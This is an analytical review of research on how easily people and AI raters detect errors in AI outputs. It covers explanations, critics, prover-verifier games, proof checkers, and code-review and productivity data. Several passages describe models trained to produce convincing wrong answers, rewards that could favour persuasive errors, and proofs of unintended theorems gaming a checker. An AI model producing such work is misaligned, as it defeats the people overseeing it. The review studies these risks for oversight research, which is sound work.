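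Highlighted text without a graph raised the share of faulty steps that participants located by 13 percentage points, about two-thirds of the graph's gain. All three interactive layouts also put the problem beside the solution, summarised its key figures and gave each quantity its own colour, so the trial can't show which feature helped most.

The verdicts are weaker evidence than the located steps. A student who called every solution wrong would have been right 90% of the time, which is higher than the average for any layout. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the trial also provides little evidence about false alarms. Because errors were so common, the differences between layouts are more informative than the rates themselves. The paper also gives the same overall test statistic for verdicts, located steps and time, which is probably a copying error, although its comparisons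 between individual layouts differ across the three measures.

### Source passages or an AI explanation

A clear layout is enough when the checker can test every step by arithmetic, but checking a factual answer usually requires a source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting material for checking factual answers. They showed 162 people AI-written answers to questions about three conservation research articles, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The model had first answered every question correctly, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong answers, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Canada.

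One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by an AI model. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the paper's averages.

| Supporting material | Time per correct verdict | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 74% | 91% | 8% |
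| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 81% | 84% | 6% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 41% | 98% | 18% |

The calculation uses the same formula as for the experiment by Wen and colleagues. People in the explanation group approved 86.5% of the answers and misjudged 19.2%, and 70% of the answers were correct. The escape rate is therefore ½ × (86.5% + 19.2% − 70%), or about 18%. Dividing that by the 30% error rate gives a false approval rate of about 60%.

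People who read explanations missed more errors but also rejected fewer right answers, so most of the harm did not show up in overall accuracy. Accuracy was 85.7% with the full article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation, and the differences were not statistically significant. Confidence did not reflect the harm either, averaging between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 in all three groups.

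In signal detection terms, the explanations mainly changed how readily people approved. Based on the group averages, sensitivity (*d′*) was about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with the paragraphs and 1.8 with the explanation. Bias (*c*) was about 0.4, 0.1 and 1.2 respectively, so the explanation group was much more inclined to approve.

The way the researchers produced the explanations probably contributed to this. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was correct or not. But the prompt asked the model to justify the answer, although the model sometimes argued against a wrong one. Participants were therefore much like Khan and colleagues' judges who heard from only one adviser. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that present evidence without recommending a verdict, or that give the case for and against. Their result is good evidence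 against one-sided explanations but weaker evidence about explanations in general.

With the retrieved paragraphs, people took 28% less time, and there was no sign that they caught fewer errors. But the paragraphs led people to reject more correct answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm an answer. In an exploratory analysis, the kind of support made no difference to accuracy on simple facts such as a location, but on answers that combined several facts, people were more accurate with the full article than with an explanation.

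The researchers also excluded articles for which participants had hardly opened the supporting material. The trial therefore measures the effect of using the material, so a company that only offers it might see a smaller effect.

### Rewriting the explanation

Zhu and colleagues rewrote models' explanations but kept the final answers, so the error rate could not change. Three AI raters then judged the answers, and the researchers compared v_bal before and after rewriting. This measure gives right and wrong answers equal weight. No people judged the rewritten explanations.

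Three of the rewrites changed only the style. One divided the reasoning into numbered steps, one made it more formal and one removed repetition. The researchers also developed two methods that add information. Reflect-and-rephrase looks for disagreement between repeated attempts at a question:

1. The researchers collect several alternative responses to the same question.
2. A rewriting model compares the original response with the alternatives and writes an analysis of where they differ, which steps could be wrong and how likely the original is to be correct.
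3. The same model rewrites the original explanation to point out the doubtful steps. It keeps the final answer and does not mention the alternatives.

If the original response divides a restaurant bill by four people but most of the alternatives divide it by five, the rewritten explanation might include a warning to check the number of people.

Oracle-rephrase gets its information from a stronger model:

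1. The rewriting model lists every claim in the explanation that someone could check.
2. The stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges each claim correct, incorrect or impossible to verify.
3. The rewriting model adds a visible note after each claim that is incorrect or impossible to verify, and leaves the final answer alone.

The table shows the change in v_bal across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first two benchmarks test mathematics, and the other two test factual knowledge. TruthfulQA consists of questions that tend to lead models into confident mistakes.

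| Rewrite | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style only (three versions) | −0.017 to +0.030 | −0.080 to −0.015 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.014 to +0.026 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | +0.024 to +0.061 | +0.027 to +0.083 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Oracle-rephrase | not tested | not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Changing the style of explanations did not reliably help, and it lowered v_bal for every model on GSM8K. The drop on GSM8K came mainly from wrong answers that raters had accepted before seeing any explanation. The share of these that raters caught after reading the explanation fell by 0.06 to 0.19. The rewriting model was instructed to preserve the reasoning, so tidier writing alone may have made the same mistakes more convincing. But it was a small model and may not always have followed this instruction.

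The students in the layout trial did benefit from a clearer presentation of the same steps, possibly because people have to remember earlier figures while reading, and the interactive layouts kept those figures in view. An AI rater has the whole text available at once, so a change of layout may not help it much.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a rewrite has to add information that helps a rater spot the error. In mathematics, repeated attempts provide some of this information, since a disagreement between them can point to a faulty step. On factual questions, the rewriting model often can't identify which of two conflicting claims is true, and reflect-and-rephrase lowered v_bal for two of the three models on TruthfulQA. Changes in stated confidence also helped little.

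The gains from both methods are modest. With reflect-and-rephrase, the share of Tulu's initially accepted wrong answers that raters caught on GSM8K rose from 0.424 to 0.606. But even without rewriting, that share varies by more than this between the paper's tests. The better evidence is that the share rose in all six combinations of model and mathematics benchmark. Raters sometimes also accepted fewer right answers, as they did with Llama's on MATH500.

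Oracle-rephrase is more useful as an experiment than as a product. It shows that raters catch more wrong answers when a reliable source marks the false claims. A developer whose model can find those claims would usually do better to correct the answer.

### Critics that point out errors

A critic leaves the output unchanged and gives the checker a list of suspected mistakes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early critic trained at OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write critiques that would earn high ratings.

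Training a critic on human approval carries the usual risk that it learns to sound right without being right. The planted bugs reduce that risk, because a rater who knows where the bug is can check whether a critique found it. Critics trained without planted bugs performed much worse in the researchers' automated evaluations.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors did, even though they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. It also reported more imaginary bugs and made more trivial complaints. Contractors who started from its critique and edited it wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer false claims than the critic made alone. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false claims, so a developer has to balance the two. All the test programs contained known bugs, so the study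 did not measure how often a critic would lead someone to reject a correct program.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without critiques found problems that serious in only 6% of the "flawless" answers. These figures don't isolate the critic's effect on raters, because the critic also chose which answers the raters with critiques reviewed. But they suggest that some answers in the training data had received top ratings despite serious problems. Under the selection argument, training would favour these answers as if they were good.

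*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a more recent tool that directs readers to individual steps in long reasoning traces, the working that some models write before they answer. It splits a trace into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then searches the web for evidence about factual claims and translates logical steps into formulas, so a separate program can test whether they follow. The interface marks suspect sentences in red and shows which later steps rely on them.

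On 13 traces that people had labelled sentence by sentence, ReasonDiag flagged 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt flagged 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. At those rates, a trace with ten errors would get about 26 flags from ReasonDiag, 8 of them correct, and about 15 from GPT-5, 6 or 7 of them correct. A reader using ReasonDiag would have to check about 11 more flags to find one or two more errors.

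Chen, Sritharan and colleagues chose this trade-off because a missed error can force readers to search the whole trace, while a false alarm only requires them to check one sentence. This assumes that readers examine each flag properly, but they may start to dismiss flags if most turn out to be wrong. The 16 people who tried the tool rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the study did not measure whether they found more errors with it than without it.

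### Training a model to write checkable answers

All of these aids leave the model unchanged, but its developer could instead train it to produce work that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first showed why such training might be necessary. They trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, the contractors became slower and less accurate because the model's solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

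This decline occurred because the reward did not encourage readable solutions. Training on approval was not the cause, since no one had rated the solutions. The short time limit probably made the decline look steeper, because longer solutions leave less time for each line.

#### The prover-verifier game

The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. Depending on its instructions, the prover earns reward for convincing the verifier with either correct solutions (the helpful role) or wrong ones (the sneaky role). After each round, the researchers retrain the verifier on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, so it learns to recognise the sneaky prover's wrong solutions.

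The game aims for two properties:

- Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even one that a prover of the same kind wrote to fool it.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. In practice, they use a small verifier because a solution it can follow may also be easy for a person to follow. The game worked when the verifier had been trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover led to strong but hard-to-read solutions.

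Contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and more of them were correct. The sneaky prover's errors became harder for contractors to spot, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Contractors' accuracy did not change significantly in a variant that rewarded only the verifier's approval, but the same caution applies to that result.

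Training changed which problems the model solved, so this experiment did not hold the answers fixed. It shows that answers can become both easier to check and more accurate, but it separates detectability from accuracy less cleanly than the layout trial did.

#### The cost in accuracy

The helpful prover was about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated it, because the prover had to find the answer and explain it clearly in the same text. They suggested having one model solve the problem and a second turn the solution into a readable explanation.

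Kim and Lee (2026) tested that idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for correctness and then left it unchanged. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work with the same answer so that a small verifier would rate it as convincing. A sneaky version of the translator argued for wrong answers. The regular translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of 1,024 test problems.

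| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in an ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The split removed almost all of the loss of accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game may exaggerate the benefit, because Kim and Lee did not let the model in that game reason before writing its proof. They acknowledge that this could explain part of its low score.

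It is still unknown whether the translated solutions make errors easier to find. Kim and Lee observed that the solutions became shorter and more structured, but did not test them on people. The reward also gives some cause for concern, because it trains the translator to favour more convincing versions even when the answer is wrong. For each problem, the translator writes four versions and the verifier scores them. When the solver's answer is wrong, a version with a below-average score loses 2 points, while an above-average one loses at most about 1.7. The verifier has to learn to reject these convincing versions, but a human reader without its training might be fooled.

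### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. The program then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. If it accepts the proof, the formal theorem is true, however long the argument is and whoever wrote it, unless the checker itself has a fault. Lean's core is kept small to make such a fault unlikely.

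About 45% of the 722 AI-written manuscripts that OpenAI released came with proof code, according to the Xena Project's blog post *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). People would have to read the arguments in the other 400 or so in full. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had a sign error, Retraction Watch reported, and the company corrected another 14 within 24 hours, according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026). A proof checker would reject a formal step with the wrong sign because it would not follow from the previous step, whereas a reader can easily miss the same error in a long manuscript.

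The checker can't verify that the formal theorem is the one the author meant to prove. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. If someone writes the gap between two natural numbers as *a − b*, the gap is zero whenever *a* is smaller. Lean would accept a valid proof about that gap, even though the theorem differs from the one in the manuscript. Lean will also accept a proof of any conclusion if the theorem's assumptions contradict each other, perhaps because one has the wrong sign.

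People therefore still have to check that the formal statement matches the written claim, that the formal proof covers the main result and not just a supporting one, and that it adds no unproved assumptions, which Lean can list. They also have to judge whether the result is new, important and properly credited.

When software has verified a model's formal proof, a reader only needs to check that the theorem statement and its definitions match the intended claim. This is usually far less work than reading the whole proof, so errors become easier to detect even if the number of mistakes stays the same. The check can still be slow, because a five-line theorem may rest on hundreds of lines of definitions. Definitions from a shared library that many mathematicians have already used are safer than new ones that an AI model wrote for the proof.

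Training could also favour the remaining errors. If a developer rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its proof, and lets the model write the formal statement too, a proof of an easier but unintended theorem earns full reward. Having people set the formal statement in advance prevents this. Where that is impractical, researchers could plant mismatches between formal statements and written claims and count how many of them mathematicians notice.

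## How much time checking takes in real work

In most studies of real work, researchers haven't planted the errors and don't know how many there are to find, so they record how long people take instead. They have timed professionals, programmers and consultants who use AI, but have rarely counted the errors left in the finished work.

Checking time differs from the detection cost because it includes the minutes people spend on outputs that contain no error and the minutes they keep reading after finding one. It can also be the same when detection costs differ. If someone reviews every draft for 109 minutes, then under the exponential model of checking they find 97% of errors when the detection cost is 30 minutes, but only 30% when it is 300 minutes.

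### Reviewing professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, using work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Across 220 of the tasks, the professionals reported needing an average of 404 minutes to do each one. Expert graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they assessed a given task.

The researchers, who work at OpenAI, used these times to estimate how much a model could speed up an expert. The expert gets a draft from the model, reviews it and redoes the whole task if the draft is not good enough. If *w* is the share of drafts that are good enough, the expected time is

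*drafting time + review time + (1 − w) × time without AI*

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per draft, and graders preferred its draft to the professional's work 39% of the time. If an expert spends 109 minutes checking each draft and redoes the task in 404 minutes the other 61% of the time, the average total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. An expert who kept asking for new drafts until one was good enough would be 1.39 times as fast. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, the expert would lose time.

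Even if every draft were good enough, the expert would still need 113.5 minutes, so the speedup cannot exceed 404/113.5, or about 3.6 times, as long as the expert reviews every output for that long. Lijo compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a job that a tool cannot speed up limits the overall gain. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but even a model whose drafts were good enough 90% of the time would make the expert only 2.6 times as fast. When OpenAI announced the benchmark, it said that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the model's time.

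The cap is approximate because the 109 minutes is grading time. Graders ranked two or more pieces of work and explained their choices, which may take longer than checking a single draft. But they did not have to put their names to the work, so they may have checked it less carefully than someone who did. The comparison also leaves out any review of the professional's own work. If that review also took 109 minutes, the cap would rise to about 4.5 times.

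The calculation has a bigger gap because it assumes that the expert recognises every unsatisfactory draft. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes. They had other experts rate a sample of the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to a professional's work. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning that the draft would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. That corresponds to roughly 2% of all GPT-5's drafts.

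Suppose the review missed half of these mistakes, and an expert working alone never made one. GPT-5 saves about 44 minutes per task, so using it would save time overall only if each missed mistake wasted less than about 73 hours. Nobody can tell whether it does save time overall without knowing how many mistakes the review misses.

Halving the review time would raise the cap from 3.6 to 6.8 times. The formula gives the same result whether errors have become easier to find, which would be an improvement, or reviewers stop looking halfway through.

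### Programmers working on their own projects

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed 16 programmers on work they would have done anyway (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Most of those who used AI worked with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

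The programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. People's own estimates of time saved are therefore a poor substitute for measuring it.

Even the measured result depends on the method of analysis. Lijo reanalysed the published data and found that the typical task took 19% longer with AI, while total hours rose by 24%. A more cautious calculation, which accounts for there being only 16 programmers, puts the 19% figure anywhere from just below zero to 42%. No programmer did the same task both with and without AI, so the data are also consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

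Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to see how programmers spent their time. In 44 recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, the programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task. They spent another 4% waiting for the AI. Three-quarters of the programmers said they read every line of AI-written code. Overall, the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

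The 9% includes time spent fixing problems as well as looking for them, and it covers suggestions with no errors as well as faulty ones, so it doesn't measure how long errors take to detect. It also leaves out testing and debugging, which the researchers labelled separately, although running the code is one of the main ways to find out that it is wrong.

The time the programmers spent on corrections after review is a better clue to what they missed. Another contributor usually reviewed each change they submitted and could ask for corrections. Lijo calculates that these corrections took an average of 14.9 minutes when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it was not, on the 230 tasks with a recorded time. The difference of 5.2 minutes is not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 12.1 minutes.

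Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. Corrections address style as well as mistakes, and a strict reviewer asks for more corrections. An error that both the programmer and the reviewer missed adds no correction time. Becker and colleagues write that the changes these projects accept rarely contain mistakes, but they base this on the projects' high standards, not on an audit.

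#### A follow-up with newer tools

These results are for the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. This time, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers (range −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both estimates are uncertain.

METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because programmers who valued AI most tended to stay out of the study or withhold tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. It concludes that AI probably sped programmers up more than it estimated, but that the data are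 very weak evidence of how much.

Timing tasks had become harder because some programmers worked on something else while an agent was busy and then struggled to report how long a task had taken them. Checking time is particularly hard to separate out when someone supervises several agents, because they may check one agent's work in short bursts between other jobs. Some participants also said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, so equal times would not have meant equally good work.

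In a separate analysis, METR (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding agent in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. Compared with the actual times, these estimates suggested that the staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI. METR describes this as a soft upper bound on the true gain. The result suggests that the 19% slowdown is out of date, but work done faster could still contain more errors.

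### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured both time and mistakes in a study of professional work. They gave consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but had been chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and others had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts. The table uses the results as Lijo reports them.

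| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 min | 84.5% | |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 min | 70.6% | 49 min |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 26.2 min | 60.0% | 47 min |

The last column shows how much a wrong answer would have to cost before the time saved was no longer worth it:

*break-even cost = minutes saved per task ÷ increase in the share of wrong answers*

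Consultants with the prompting overview saved 11.5 minutes per task, but their share of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher, so they saved about 47 minutes for each additional wrong answer (11.5 / 0.245). For those with GPT-4 alone, the figure was about 49 minutes (6.8 / 0.139). Using GPT-4 was therefore worthwhile only if catching and undoing each additional wrong answer later took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. Doing the whole task without AI took only about ten minutes less than that, and a client who had acted on a wrong recommendation would probably lose far more than that time is worth.

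The break-even figure doesn't depend on deciding in advance how serious a mistake is. People who know how much time they lose to a wrong answer can compare it with the 48 minutes. But the figure applies only to this task. On a task within GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI were about 25% faster and their work scored at least 30% higher for quality, so there was no trade-off between speed and quality.

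Lijo points out that the consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or may have checked little because a mistake in an experiment had no consequences for them. The published data fit both explanations. They also do not measure checking time separately, and the table gives the share of wrong answers that consultants submitted but not how many of GPT-4's mistakes they caught. Two groups could submit equally many wrong answers even if one caught half of its model's errors and the other caught none, provided the first group's model was wrong twice as often.

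AI can slow people down while improving their work. In a study by Goh and colleagues that Lijo also lists, physicians with AI took about two minutes longer per case, but their reasoning scores were 6.5% higher. The result would have looked like a failure if only time had been measured.

### How many people say they check

Outside experiments, people can choose not to check. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in May 2025, using a sample that matched the US population on age, gender, race, region and income. Seventy per cent said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

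Respondents answered an open question about whether, why and how they checked AI results. Of the 890 who gave valid answers, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, while 24% said they checked rarely or never. Only 25% mentioned comparing the results with another source, such as a search engine or website, although others may have done so without mentioning it.

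Some people who did not check said they used AI only for unimportant things, or that checking would defeat the purpose of saving time. Others checked at first but stopped once they trusted the results.

The answers most relevant to detectability came from the 11% who said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that these users may not check an answer whose errors are all hard to spot. The reviewers in Bartolucci and Vivo's model similarly let through drafts without warning signs.

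The survey relies on self-reports and did not time anyone or test what they caught. In the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, nearly everyone checked in some way but most of the silent defects remained, so the detection probability can be low even when most people check. The survey also predates the newest models, and Kelley and colleagues expect that checking habits may change as mistakes become fewer or subtler.

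### Reviewing code that agents write

Software projects keep detailed records of their reviews. A programmer or coding agent usually submits a change as a pull request, which others can discuss before someone merges it into the project. The table compares agents' pull requests with people's, using results from three 2026 papers: *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues), *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*

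| Source | Time until an agent's change is merged | Discussion of agents' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Several times shorter | Less |
| *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* | Longer | Slightly more |
| *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* | Slightly shorter | More |

The results partly depend on which agents researchers study and what people use them for. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that changes from OpenAI's Codex were merged quickly while those from Copilot and Claude took longer, and suggests that people may give Codex simpler tasks. An average can also hide two very different outcomes. According to *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), agents' changes tend either to be merged instantly or to fail after repeated attempts.

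Time until merging is a poor measure of how long checking takes, because a pull request may wait for days before anyone starts reviewing it. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, notes that people sometimes open a pull request before they finish the code, so the recorded time can also include writing it.

Review comments reflect checking more directly, but they are no easier to interpret. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. More rounds could mean that the code had more errors, that its errors were easier to notice or that reviewers were more suspicious. If reviewers object to 10 of 100 changes, there may have been 10 errors and they caught them all, or there may have been 40 and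 they caught a quarter.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent rather than criticism, compared with under 2% on pull requests by people. In the same study, 58% of the agents' pull requests with any recorded review had been reviewed only by other agents. A project can therefore have many review comments without a person having read the code, though people may also read code without commenting.

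Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for changes by people. But Yu and colleagues found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, so the drop in unreviewed changes may not mean a return to caution.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that agents' changes get more independent review than people's changes if the person who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that person counts as the author. Counting that person as the author seems safer for estimating detection, because someone who asked for the code may share the misunderstanding that led to the error.

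*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports figures from Faros AI, which sells tools for tracking software teams. By May 2026 its data covered 22,000 developers. Individual output had risen, but review time had grown several times faster. So had bugs per developer and incidents per pull request, which are signs of problems that got past review.

Problems after release increased along with review time, so a longer review is not necessarily a better one. These figures are not evidence that errors had become harder to detect, because larger changes, overworked reviewers or a higher error rate could produce the same pattern. They also come from a vendor's customers, not from a controlled trial.

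### Refereeing AI-produced mathematics

Comparable figures for the time experts spend checking AI-produced proofs are hard to find. *Lower Bounds for Advection-Diffusion Equations* (2026) describes an AI system that produced 66 candidate proofs and accepted 14. An expert then confirmed all 14. The AI work cost about $600 and took less than 36 hours, but neither figure includes the expert's checking.

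The number of reviews does not measure how long the checking took. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. No confirmed error in a main result remained, but the assessments varied widely in depth. Some worked through individual lemmas, while others focused on the overall structure or on how the proof used earlier results. Three of the ten results had only one assessment.

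Two reviewers can also disagree about whether they have checked a result. One reviewer of a proof of a geometry conjecture recommended minor revisions, and the other recommended major ones because several steps were too compressed to verify independently. Sienicki and Sienicki classify this as incomplete verification, distinct from both an error and a clean result. Recording only "no error found" would make the proof look better checked than it was.

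Reviewers can also lose time to false alarms. One reported an error in a proof about quantum games, then withdrew the objection after finding that software had dropped a bar from a symbol when extracting text from the PDF. The missing bar had turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, but the manuscript's formula was correct.

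Repeated checks may also miss the same error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof in which a checking tool called OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke it. The same tool found a significant mistake in each of 11 preprints that had passed OpenAI's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held in the revised papers.

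Human checking can lag well behind the production of proofs. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) presents its AI-assisted proof as a preliminary report because no person had yet independently worked through every long argument line by line. The paper states that this checking remains to be done. A reader who knew only that the proof had passed two outside AI-assisted audits might assume it was finished.

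### What a short review can mean

Suppose three teams used to spend 20 minutes reviewing each AI draft and now spend five. The first has a new tool that links every figure to its source, which has cut the time needed to detect an error from 10 minutes to 2. The second has too much other work to check properly. The third wrongly believes that the model rarely makes mistakes. The second and third teams would still need 10 minutes to detect an error.

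If 10 of every 100 drafts are wrong, the exponential model implies that, per 100 drafts, about one wrong draft gets past the first team and about six get past each of the others. All three teams report saving 15 minutes per draft. When they spent 20 minutes on each draft, they all let through between one and two wrong drafts per 100, so only the first team has made its checking more efficient.

The teams need a blind audit of the drafts they approved to find the errors their reviewers missed. Counting corrections isn't enough, because the second and third teams would each correct about four drafts, which could suggest that the model makes few errors. The audit also has to cover comparable work done without AI, because people make mistakes too. In the consulting experiment, 15.5% of the answers people gave without GPT-4 were wrong.

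The audit would show that the first team's short reviews work and the others' do not, but it could not show whether the cause was neglect or misplaced trust, because both leave the same errors behind. Asking the reviewers how often they think the model is wrong would help distinguish the two. If the second team's estimate is roughly right, its reviewers need more time. The third team's estimate would be far too low, and its reviewers might go back to checking properly once they saw the audit.

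## How to run an evaluation that reports detectability

A blind audit of finished work shows how many errors got past a team. It doesn't show whether one model's errors are harder to find than another's, because the reviewers chose how long to look. To compare models, an evaluator has to fix the checking conditions and time the search. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Dissanayake and colleagues recorded when checkers spotted an error. A fuller test would have six steps:

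1. Collect wrong answers that the models produced themselves, since planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Establish the right answers without help from the checkers, and drop any question whose answer is in dispute.
2. Compare the models on questions that both got wrong, so that harder questions can't explain a difference. Report each model's other errors separately, because users meet those too.
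3. Recruit one pool of checkers and give them all the same tools, instructions, time limit and pay, with a bonus for correct verdicts. Assign outputs at random, hide which model wrote them, and never show a checker the same question twice.
4. Mix in correct outputs from both models, and state what share of the pool is wrong.
5. Have checkers mark the faulty passage as soon as they notice it, so that the recorded time leaves out any repair.
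6. For each model, plot the share of errors found against the minutes spent. Beside it, plot the share of correct outputs that checkers had rejected by the same time, because a checker who rejects everything in the first minute would find every error.

### What counts as finding an error

A checker who calls a solution wrong for a mistaken reason has not found the error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets that can be used to test whether a checker has found the actual error. In these datasets, experts either confirmed that a long solution is correct or identified what is wrong with it.

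| Dataset | Subject | Usable items | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | 222 | AI solutions with the model's own mistakes |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Graduate-level science | 382 | Flawed solutions written by experts |
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics | 190 | Correct and flawed AI solutions |
| Python650 | Programming | 1,266 | AI arguments for and against a program |
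| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language | 372 | AI solutions that experts labelled sentence by sentence |

Establishing the right answers is hard. Of the 319 items in the medical set, the experts marked only 222 as unambiguous enough to use.

Recchia and colleagues score a checker separately on recognising that a solution is flawed and on describing the flaw. On the science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but was worse at identifying the flaw. A clinician working alone described the flaw correctly in 34% of the flawed medical solutions, compared with 80% for the best AI model. The hardest items were arguments with a correct verdict on a program but faulty reasoning. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of these and the human experts in 26%, although the experts disagreed with one another about what the flaws were.

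Some of the flaws in these datasets are artificial, and an AI model decided whether a checker's description matched the expert's. An evaluator could reuse the errors but would still have to time the checkers, because neither score includes checking time.

In long tasks, the location of an error can be disputed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents back to the earliest faulty step, which typically came 18% of the way through. People had already labelled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the AI model placed the origin earlier in 37 of those. A checker who marked either step might have found the same error, so the evaluator should decide before the test which steps will count as a correct detection.

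### What the checkers expect

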